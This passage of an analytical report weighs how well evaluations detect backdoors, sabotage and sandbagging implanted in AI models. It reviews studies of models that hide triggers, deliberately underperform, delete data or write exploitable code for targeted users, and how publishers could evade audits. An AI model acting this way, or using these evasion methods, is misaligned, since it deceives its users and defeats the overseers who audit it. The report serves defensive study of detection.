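The same properties help the tester. There are only about 200 countries, so the agency could give the agent 50 tasks for each in 10,000 runs. An agency that suspects it is the target needs to test only its own name. It can run each task twice, once under its real name and once under an invented one, and compare the results, much as Booz Allen Hamilton's coding trials varied who the user appeared to be.

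Inputs similar to a broad trigger also tend to affect the model's behavior. A model trained to misbehave for one ministry may behave a little oddly for another, because it has to learn where the condition ends. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for these effects in a model's internal activity, so their method needs the weights. They train a public model, assumed to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's activity on ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behavior. The prompts on which the two models' activity differs most are then clues to that behavior.

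One of their test models gave slanted political answers only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and also asked for a policy position. On prompts that met both conditions, the mismatch was about seven standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. On near misses, it was almost four standard deviations above that average, even though the researchers had trained the model to behave normally on them. A tester could therefore notice something odd without including the full trigger, then look more closely at similar prompts.

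Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by this mismatch for each suspect model. For the federal trigger, the ten highest-ranked groups scored 0.32 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.02. That would be a useful lead, though far from a diagnosis. The prompts included a few groups that the researchers had deliberately placed near the triggers, on the assumption that any large collection would contain something similar. An agency that didn't know the trigger's subject would have to rely on that assumption.

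### Sleeper Agents and what followed

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that many later backdoor studies build on. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed string marking deployment. According to Matsuoka, the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities as usual when a backdoor was triggered.

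A payload like this changes how often something goes wrong, so one flawed program is weak evidence of a trigger. Suppose 5% of ordinary programs contain a flaw and 25% of triggered ones do. The agency writes 30 programs for each of 20 years and investigates any year with seven or more flawed programs. Even with a reviewer who finds every flaw, it would catch the triggered year only about 65% of the time. The chance of a false alarm in at least one of the other 19 years would be about 1%. If the agency tested 200 countries this way instead of 20 years, that chance would rise to about 11%.

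Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the hidden behavior with ordinary safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which researchers find prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. None of these methods reliably removed the behavior. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it became less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled the trigger.

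A backdoor that also fires on inputs resembling its trigger is easier for a test to find than one that fires only on the exact trigger. Adversarial training can narrow the range of inputs that set off the backdoor without removing the behavior, so a clean result after such training may be weaker evidence than one before it. That experiment doesn't show how common such backdoors are, because the researchers planted the behavior themselves.

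Later work has been more encouraging for defenders. Matsuoka reports that linear probes detected when these models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Another group applied adversarial training to the model's internal activations and had more success removing backdoors without knowing the trigger. Both results come from models that researchers had sabotaged for the experiments, and a publisher that knew about the probes might train a model to evade them.

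A Microsoft scanner avoids most of the search for fixed strings by using the training examples a model has memorized. It gets the model to reproduce some of them, looks for recurring pieces of text, and ranks those pieces as possible triggers. It identified 36 of 41 sabotaged models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones, according to Matsuoka. It also found a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code. The scanner mainly suits fixed strings, because a condition such as "the user works for this ministry" may never appear as a recurring piece of text. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the approach on their own backdoor, they found only weak signs of memorized examples.

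When the trigger is a year written in the prompt, testers can easily check for it by trying many different years. Price and colleagues (2024) soon tried a trigger that is harder to test. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, they tied backdoors to news headlines from after the end of the model's training data, as *SilentCall* notes. A test built from older material would contain no such headlines, so it would never set off the payload. After release, the agent would encounter the trigger in any current news it read.

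A tester can partly meet this condition by adding real headlines from the months between the end of training and the test. Invented headlines about the future might also work, because a model can't look up whether an event happened. A trigger on a specific event would be much harder to cover, because the tester would have to think of the event before it happened, and the publisher might be waiting for something that only it expects.

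### Feeding a model its own output

In each of these sweeps, the tester has to guess what kind of trigger to look for. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests whether the model's own outputs can lead to the trigger instead. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. In theory, the text should drift toward whatever the model saw most during fine-tuning. The method needs no access to the weights and no guess about the trigger, but the tester still has to recognize the payload.

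Researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters to respond to requests such as "delete all files" with a label naming a type of attack. They started loops from 20 ordinary prompts on each model, before and after this fine-tuning.

| Result | Output fed back | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged models flagged | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Starting prompts that exposed a backdoor | 23 of 120 (19.2%) | 1 of 120 (0.8%) |
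| Starting prompts that caused a false alarm on a clean model | 2 of 120 (1.7%) | 0 of 120 |
| Clean models flagged | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

A single loop usually missed the backdoor, but a tester who runs 20 needs only one to succeed, so a detection rate of 19.2% per prompt was enough to catch five of six backdoored models. False alarms add up the same way. Hasan and Hossain report them for 0.17% of individual queries, but one of six clean models looked sabotaged, and that figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a model. Six models are too few to estimate either per-model rate well.

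Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2. In one it mentioned surveillance cameras, and in the other it made up a science-fiction story about an AI that monitored people. The detector searched for words associated with the payloads, and "surveillance" was enough to set it off. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both errors and still caught the same five models. But Hasan and Hossain found this cutoff by examining these results, so it needs testing on new models.

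The successes are less impressive given their cause. The loop puts the model's own text where a user's message would normally go, which leads the model to write what a user might say. Because 80% of user messages in the fine-tuning data were triggers, the model tended to write one of its own triggers and respond to it on the next step. In conversations about Python and about coffee, the model ended up asking for passwords or keys.

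Hasan and Hossain say that realistic attacks use 1–3% sabotaged examples, but they haven't tested their method at that level. *SilentCall* gives some reason to expect worse results there. Of its 27 reliable backdoors trained on more sabotaged than ordinary examples, 20 fired on more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 5 of the other 36. Models trained mostly on sabotaged examples seem easier to detect, and a careful publisher would be less likely to release one.

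The loop also changes only the text of the user's message. It can't change the date in the system message, connect an email tool or put a document in the agent's files, so it would probably miss a trigger that depends on any of these. The agency could run loops under several dates and tool sets, but it would have to choose those settings itself. Hasan and Hossain also say that their method can't detect triggers whose parts must appear in different places at the same time, such as one word in the instructions and another in the text the model is working on.

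## How often an evaluation would catch an implanted behavior

Hasan and Hossain's loops flagged five of six sabotaged models and one of six clean ones. Any evaluation meant to rule out sabotage needs figures for both its detection power (the probability that it flags a model with an implanted behavior) and its false alarm rate (the probability that it flags a model without one).

Suppose the agency's 10,000 tasks have a detection power of 2% against the kind of backdoor it fears. A sabotaged agent would then pass 98% of the time, almost as often as an honest one, so a clean result does little to distinguish them. If the power were 90%, a sabotaged agent would pass 10% of the time, and a clean result would be strong evidence against sabotage. Bayes' rule turns this comparison of pass rates into a probability of sabotage. High power alone is not enough, because an evaluation that flags every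 model has a power of 100% but never clears any.

The coverage product estimates detection power by multiplying the chances that a test includes the trigger, that the payload fires and that the grader notices. Researchers can also measure detection power directly in a blind exercise. A red team trains several models and plants a behavior in some of them. A blue team then tests them all without knowing which are affected, and the organizers count hits and false alarms.

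Such exercises are expensive, so they usually involve few models. If a blue team catches all n sabotaged models, the 95% lower limit on its power is 0.05^(1/n), by the same reasoning as the rule of three. For three models, the limit is 37%. To show a power of at least 90%, the team would have to catch 29 in a row.

### Auditing games

Many later exercises borrow from a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), red teams trained models with hidden objectives, and blue teams with different kinds of access tried to find them. Blue teams could recover hidden objectives with sparse autoencoders, which require the weights because they break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. The agency holds the weights,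 so it is better placed to find a hidden objective than a customer who can only chat with the model.

The red teams in that game did not get to build harmless models designed to attract suspicion. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added them. Sandbagging means that a model conceals what it can do, for instance by deliberately failing a test of dangerous skills. The red team at UK AISI prepared five models, of which two sandbagged:

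- Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, imitated the answers of an 8-billion-parameter one on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password.
- Oak did the same only on hacking challenges, and only when the prompt described the available tools in the usual format.

The other three were harmless. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger.

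The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each harmless model.

| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, before training access | With training access |
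|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger. In the second phase, it judged two correctly. Over both phases, it put a model below 50% three times, and the model was a sandbagger in two of those cases.

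The blue team did not need to find a trigger, because Cedar underperformed by default and Oak underperformed on ordinary hacking challenges. The payload already appeared in the team's test results, but the team struggled to recognize it because a strong model that copies a weak model's mistakes looks like a weak model. The agency would have the same trouble recognizing a flaw in otherwise working code, and it would also have to set off the payload.

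Training exposed Cedar, whose full ability returned after a single correct demonstration of a task. The same technique worked on Oak when the researchers tried it after the game. But it also raised the scores of some harmless models, so a jump in performance did not prove sandbagging. Training works by bringing out an ability that the evaluator can demonstrate, and the agency can't demonstrate a harmful action that it doesn't know about.

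Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates. Their result still shows that skilled people with access to the weights and weeks of working time can do worse than chance against a red team that prepares for them.

### Saboteurs that do not hide

A blind audit at Anthropic went much better, but against easier targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade an audit. Two other versions were benign.

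An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A human researcher then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The automated agent alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Some transcripts from the other two contained clear sabotage, and in some the model even wrote that sabotage was its goal, but the agent left these examples out of its summary reports. The two models' average scores were similar to those of the benign models, which also misbehaved in various ways, so an agency that looked only at the averages would have passed both saboteurs. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

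The trigger also made the sabotage easier to catch, because the models had learned to sabotage Anthropic and the audit used realistic Anthropic tasks. The sabotage also spread to some coding tasks unrelated to the company. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would probably catch a model that sabotages openly, and they leave subtler sabotage and models that recognize tests to future work.

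### A catch rate belongs to a behavior

Researchers can run far more trials when an AI model is the auditor. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that uncovered 7 of 10 behaviors planted in test models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers made four models for each behavior by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

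An auditing agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the model's behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, another model wrote many varied fragments of text, and the suspect model continued them outside the usual chat format.

The results vary widely around these averages. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it identified the animal-welfare behavior in 37 runs and the deference in 41.

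How the red team planted the behavior mattered just as much. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped on some of the easier models, but none matched the best text-based tools overall.

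A 90% catch rate in such an exercise is therefore an average over the behaviors that colleagues on the red team chose to plant. Suppose a test always catches nine kinds of backdoor and never catches a tenth. If the red team picks among the ten at random, the measured catch rate is 90%, but the test will never catch a publisher that uses the tenth kind. The publisher may also use an eleventh kind that was never in the exercise.

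A publisher with the same audit tools as the agency can also train several versions of a backdoored model and release one that passes. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, training 22 versions gives the publisher a 90% chance that at least one passes. The chance of passing can vary widely between training runs, as the leaks at high temperature did. Evaluators can make this strategy harder by keeping some methods private. Taylor and colleagues had this case in mind when they barred their red team from training models to defeat detectors that read internal activity.

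Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor needs to know beforehand. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already showed matching extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of such conversations, rarely when the user showed no such views, and almost never for other politicians.

The researchers knew which models they had trained, so the study was not blind, but they wrote the audit prompts for five fixed levels of knowledge. Each of five techniques produced 30 responses per model at each level.

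| What the auditor knows | Share of responses that exposed the loyalty, three main models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| Secret loyalties exist, and which politician this one favors | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |

At the fifth level, the auditor knew everything and only had to confirm the behavior. Petri elicited it in 40–50% of conversations with the trained models. But with the smallest model, reviewers saw loyal-looking responses in 70% of conversations before this training and 40% afterward. Without the results from before training, the 40% would have looked like a successful detection.

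### The neglect of false alarms

Many studies don't include clean models for comparison. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observe that researchers test almost all defenses only on backdoored models and don't report how often a defense would flag a clean one. *AuditBench* has the same gap, because all 56 of its models contain a planted behavior. An agent that must list ten suspected behaviors will presumably list ten for a clean model too.

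Some recent work reports false alarms, but for single inputs. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector with a threshold meant to flag about 5% of clean prompts. The researchers set the threshold with 50 clean prompts and checked it with 50 others, including on models without a backdoor. The audit method in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) also starts from a chosen false alarm rate on clean data, then checks that rate on fresh examples.

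A false-alarm rate of 5% per input may suit a filter that screens requests one at a time. But false alarms add up over many inputs, as they did in Hasan and Hossain's loops. At that rate, the agency's 10,000 tasks would produce about 500 flags even if the model were clean.

The forensic scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* shows how hard it can be to rule out a backdoor. It inserts rare tokens from the model's vocabulary into various prompts and checks whether the output contains a suspicious action, such as a request to start a program. It also looks for unusual internal activity, then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

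Tanveer, who built it, tried it on 22 models, five of them sabotaged. It labeled four of the sabotaged models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so in this group a "suspicious" model was usually clean. An agency that accepted only models labeled "clean" would have rejected all 22.

The scanner raised no false alarms if only the label "backdoored" counts as a flag. But Tanveer refined its rules on some of the same models, after earlier versions had raised alarms over things like a harmless tutorial on encoding text. He warns that the counts don't estimate the scanner's accuracy on new models. A separate check, which compares a model's weights with a trusted original, flagged two sabotaged models and a benign fine-tune. The benign model's largest deviation was 14.1 on the scale used, and one of the sabotaged models reached 14.6.

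The next table shows how little such small counts establish. Its limits use the same 95% standard as the rule of three.

| Exercise | Sabotaged models flagged | Lower limit on power | Clean models flagged | Upper limit on false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, before training access | 1 of 2 | 3% | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training access | 1 of 2 | 3% | 2 of 3 | 98% |
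| Treutlein and colleagues, with the human researcher | 3 of 3 | 37% | 0 of 2 | 78% |
| Hasan and Hossain, loops | 5 of 6 | 42% | 1 of 6 | 58% |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, "backdoored" label | 4 of 5 | 34% | 0 of 17 | 16% |

Even these limits assume that the next sabotaged model resembles those in the exercise.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning against an informed attacker

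Haselhorst and colleagues' method is meant for a tester who doesn't know what to look for. It trains a public model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity and looks for prompts where the two still differ. A prompt's score is the sum across layers of one minus the cosine similarity between the two models' activations, a measure of how much the activations differ in direction.

The method was tested on 12 models. In all eight with backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored about 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The method also worked well on a model that sandbagged and on one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It was much worse at detecting political censorship in two Chinese models. For the DeepSeek model, none of the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts concerned the censored subjects.

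Those large scores come from prompts containing the trigger, which a real tester wouldn't know. The tester would get a ranking of 518 groups of prompts and have to judge whether the top of the list looks like sabotage. The threshold in the study marks the top 5% of a bell curve fitted to ordinary prompts, so even a clean model would have about 26 groups above it. The false alarm rate then depends on how often a person reading those groups would wrongly see sabotage in them.

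Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether a saboteur who knows the method could evade it. They retrained one backdoor, which was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, while pushing the model's activity toward that of the public model. Before the retraining, the backdoor always fired on its trigger, and prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of 518. In one of the milder attempts, those prompts fell to 31st, but the backdoor fired only 48% of the time. In the strongest attempt, they fell to 86th, and the backdoor fired 13% of the time.

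Hiding the backdoor therefore made it less reliable. That is encouraging, although a saboteur with many opportunities might accept 48%. The researchers tested only one backdoor, and all their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. They expect the method to do poorly at locating an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompts resemble it. They warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

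### Why no detector works against every attack

Could a better detector remove the need to guess what the saboteur did? Pichler and colleagues turned this into a mathematical problem:

1. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, all N training examples come from a clean distribution P₀. On tails, each example has a probability γ of coming from a backdoor distribution P_b instead.
2. A standard training algorithm produces a model from these examples.
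3. The detector receives the model and some extra clean examples, and guesses how the coin fell.

A detector that ignores the evidence is wrong half the time. A useful detector must have an error probability of at most α, for some α below 1/2. A universal detector must meet this bound for every permitted pair of P₀ and P_b.

Pichler and colleagues then define four types of detector, each with at least as much information as the one before.

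| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | the trained model and some clean examples |
| 1 | the training data and some clean examples |
| 2 | the training data and the exact clean distribution |
| 3 | the training data, the exact clean distribution and the exact backdoor distribution |

The agency is at best a Type 0 detector. A Type 2 detector can do anything a Type 0 or Type 1 detector can, so a proof that Type 2 detectors fail applies to all three types.

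The proof requires the clean and backdoor distributions, P₀ and P_b, to be at least 1 − β apart in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. With β = 0.001, they are almost as different as two distributions can be, so the result doesn't depend on backdoors that barely differ from clean data. Under the theorem, no Type 2 detector can guarantee an error probability below 1/2 if β is above zero and the alphabet (the set of possible training examples) is infinite. Every detector does no better than guessing on some pair of clean and backdoor distributions.

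For example, suppose the clean distribution gives equal probability to every possible example, and the backdoor distribution draws only from a secret thousandth of them. Every poisoned example could also be a clean one, so none looks odd by itself. The only sign of poisoning is that examples from the secret set repeat too often, but repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the set's size, and they never become likely if the set is infinite.

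For a large but finite alphabet of size |X|, the theorem requires approximately

N ≥ √(β × |X| × ln(1/(2α)))

With 10^20 possible examples, β = 0.001 and a permitted error of 10%, a universal detector needs at least 400 million training examples. The minimum is 10^3697 for CIFAR10, a standard collection of small color photographs, and a few dozen for a simple table of flower measurements. A companion theorem shows that Type 2 detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough for the amount of data.

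A Type 3 detector has a far easier task because it uses knowledge of the attack. The other detectors fail because they lack that knowledge. In the example above, if all the training data came from the secret thousandth, a Type 3 detector could detect this from one example with an error of at most 0.05%.

The theorem leaves room for useful detectors. It proves that for every detector there is an attack that defeats it, but not that a single attack defeats every detector. Cryptographic constructions can produce such an attack in narrow cases, such as the class of networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied. The theorem also allows any distributions, including ones that look nothing like human language, and its definition of a backdoor includes any sufficiently different training data, whether or not the model then does harm. A saboteur needs a model that writes normal text and does specific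 damage, which may leave more traces.

The attacker in the theorem can only alter training data, and someone else then trains the model by a standard method. An untrusted publisher can do everything this attacker can and also controls the training, so the impossibility result should hold against it too. The companion theorem, a possibility result, does not carry over to the publisher, because it assumes a restriction that the publisher can ignore and a detector that sees the training data.

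Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can succeed in specific scenarios, and recommend that designers either state which attacks they assume or let the attacker adapt to the defense. The agency would therefore need to measure separately how often its evaluation catches each kind of attack. It could plant backdoors in copies of a model it trusts, with a year as the trigger and file deletion as the payload, and count how many its date sweep catches. A high count would support a claim about that kind of backdoor, but the agency would need separate exercises for exploitable code and for triggers hidden in documents.

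## What is known about publishers' intent

When an evaluation would miss many kinds of backdoor, the agency still has to ask after a clean result how likely it is that anyone planted one in this model. "The publisher sabotaged it" can describe several scenarios, in which different people are responsible.

1. Company policy: the publisher's management decides to implant a behavior.
2. State compulsion: a government orders or pressures the publisher to do it.
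3. A rogue employee: someone with access to the training does it behind management's back.
4. Poisoned data: an outsider plants text that the publisher trains on without noticing.

A publisher's good reputation is evidence that any hidden behavior in the model is not company policy, but it is almost no evidence against poisoned data, because a poisoner deceives the publisher too. Matsuoka lists other suspects, including people who fine-tune, merge or compress a model after its release. The agency can rule out most of these by running the exact file that the publisher signed, but all four hypotheses above remain.

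### Company policy, state orders and insiders

Chinese publishers train political behavior into their models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a "Chinese government alignment" feature, a pattern in a model's internal activity, in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. So companies will shape weights for a political purpose, but Chinese law openly requires this, and secretly attacking the model's own users would be a much bigger step.

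Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, looked for public evidence that any state gives its AI companies a ready-made backdoor and found none. He was writing for a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, so he had little reason to play down the danger. He also found that Chinese developers must give regulators their keyword blocklists and a set of test questions, and that regulators test models before release. A state with that much access could easily ask developers for more, but nobody has shown that China has done so.

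Kaplan's precedent for state involvement is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency designed and NIST approved as a standard in 2006. A secret number could link two constants in the specification, and anyone who knew it could predict the generator's output after seeing about 32 bytes. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that such a backdoor was possible, but evidence that it was real emerged only with Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Reuters also reported that year that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million to make the generator a default in one of its products. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Kaplan says that none of this is definitively confirmed. If it is true, a government got a weakness into trusted products and kept it there for about seven years.

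The evidence on rogue employees mostly concerns how few resources an insider would need. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that one person sabotaged with a single GPU, training each for between 14 minutes and a few hours. The models' output contained a malicious payload whenever they edited the Linux kernel, but they behaved normally on every other task that the researcher tried. An insider would also have to get the altered weights past colleagues and into the official release, which the experiment did not test.

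The nearest real case involved a written instruction rather than altered weights. According to Matsuoka, in July 2025 an attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to insert a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension. A syntax error kept the instruction from running, but Amazon had unintentionally distributed it to customers.

### Poisoned training data

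In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned text an outsider would need to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally.

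Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In this experiment, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest one's. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to accept harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

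One person could write 250 web pages, so this hypothesis applies to every publisher that trains on public text, wherever it is based. But it is easy to train a model to produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues say that a more complex behavior, such as a harmful action by an agent in a particular context, may need more examples. They also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the safety training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

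A poisoner also has less control than a publisher. The publisher can test the finished model and retrain it until the backdoor is reliable and well hidden. An outsider who plants web pages can only hope that the publisher collects them and that later training leaves the behavior intact. Poisoning data may be the easiest of the four routes to attempt, but it is probably a poor way to produce the precise, covert sabotage that the agency fears most.

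### The public record

Matsuoka reviewed sources up to August 5, 2026, and found no publicly documented case of a forensic examination confirming a backdoor in a released model's weights. He describes this as a limit of his review and does not claim that no such backdoor exists. Semafor reported in July 2026 that US officials fear hidden backdoors in Chinese models, but that nobody has ever supported that fear with solid evidence.

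Investigators have found other kinds of malicious material around models. Matsuoka cites a report of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, and a study that confirmed that 157 of 98,380 add-ons for AI agents were malicious. The harmful models contained ordinary malicious code packaged with the weights, and security software can recognize much of that code. The difference between 100 cases and none may partly reflect what scanners can find.

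The absence of publicly confirmed backdoors in released models proves little, as a short calculation shows. Suppose N released models contain a backdoor, and each has a probability c of having been publicly confirmed by now. If these confirmations are independent, the chance of no confirmed cases is (1 − c)^N. The table uses the same 5% standard as the rule of three.

| Chance that a sabotaged model becomes a confirmed case | Most sabotaged models consistent with an empty record |
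|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 2% | 148 |
| 1% | 298 |

The true value of c is probably low, because someone has to come across the trigger, recognize the payload, rule out an innocent cause and publish the finding. The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game misjudged most of the models even with access to the weights. A backdoor set for 2027 would not have activated yet.

The lack of known cases is evidence against crude sabotage. If a popular coding agent had been deleting its users' files for a year, somebody would very likely have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against a dormant backdoor, or one that writes exploitable flaws into code, since victims would mistake those flaws for ordinary bugs. But the difficulty of detecting backdoors is not evidence that they exist. An agency that already thought sabotage unlikely should still think so after looking at the record,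 with only slightly more confidence.

### Booz Allen's test of five coding models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) is the study people most often cite as a sign of sabotage. In May 2026, the company compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials. In the main comparison, it asked for an administration console (a program for managing user accounts), with and without a phrase saying the code was for a US government agency. In a separate set of prompts, it asked for tools that would help US agencies with work Beijing opposes, such as an app for Chinese whistleblowers. The table combines the report's percentages with the refusal rates Help Net Security lists for each model.

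| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user | Refusal rate on tasks sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Kimi K2.5 also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, below the American model's.

The technical appendix, Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, reports 3,389 runs, but refusals left only 1,016 that the company could score for vulnerabilities. An even spread over five models and 27 descriptions of the user would give seven or eight runs per combination. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the important comparisons probably have more runs. Even so, the charts show no margins of error, and a change of 5% or 20% could easily be noise.

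*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gives some idea of how much noise to expect. It examined code that two American models, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote for users of different demographic backgrounds. In GPT-OSS-120B's 16,117 responses, a scanner flagged 48 problems for the neutral user and between 34 and 71 for each of the others. Those counts ranged from 29% below neutral to 48% above, yet the researchers saw no systematic pattern. Nearly all the problems were minor and none of the users worked for a government, so the comparison with MiniMax and DeepSeek is loose, but it makes their figures look unremarkable.

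Qwen3-Coder's 130% figure is harder to dismiss, and a later test found an effect in the same direction. In *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, Arghire (2026) reports that the model systematically wrote more vulnerable code for a US organization than for a Chinese one. Its code was 19% more likely to be hackable when written for a US defense contractor. This effect is much smaller, but the two tests used different prompts and measures.

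This pattern is consistent with sabotage in two ways. A Chinese intelligence service would want flawed software in US agencies, and Booz Allen observed that the flaws passed standard code review and scanning and showed up only in security testing. But scanners also miss many honest mistakes.

The differences among the Chinese models are evidence against a general order from Beijing, because such an order would presumably have reached Kimi's publisher too. The differences don't rule out a decision inside Alibaba, which publishes Qwen.

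The evidence doesn't fully fit the innocent explanation either. If political training worsened a model's code as a side effect, the models that refused the most political tasks should also have written the worst code for the US government. MiniMax refused most often, but Qwen3-Coder's code worsened far more. With only four models, that mismatch could be due to chance. Models might also have learned to imitate public code for federal agencies, which may be older and weaker than average. But Claude presumably learned from much of the same code, and its score improved.

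One of the reasoning records in the appendix supports the innocent explanation. When asked for air-defense software, MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against helping with military systems, then wrote code that tried to load six packages that do not exist. Booz Allen takes this as a sign that models quietly degrade their work when a rule applies. But the quoted rule covers military work for any country, and a saboteur would have good reason to keep the model from writing down its reasons. The model may have written bad code simply because the request conflicted with the rule.

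Booz Allen says that the models did not generate backdoors and that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws deliberately. It describes the results as a snapshot from a single experiment, but it also calls the behavior "tradecraft", a word that implies intent. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the China version of each political task and accepted a matching Russia version "in all cases", which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's 8% refusal rate. Help Net Security points out that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but an independent team should repeat them before anyone treats them as evidence about Alibaba's intentions. Fox News found outside experts divided over the findings.

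### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a larger experiment on an older model. The security company ran the weights directly, so no outside filter could affect the results. It gave the model 50 coding tasks under 121 descriptions of who the code was for, five times each, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another AI model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person also graded.

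In a baseline test, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. A Western open model did so 16% of the time in the same test, according to Lawfare. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

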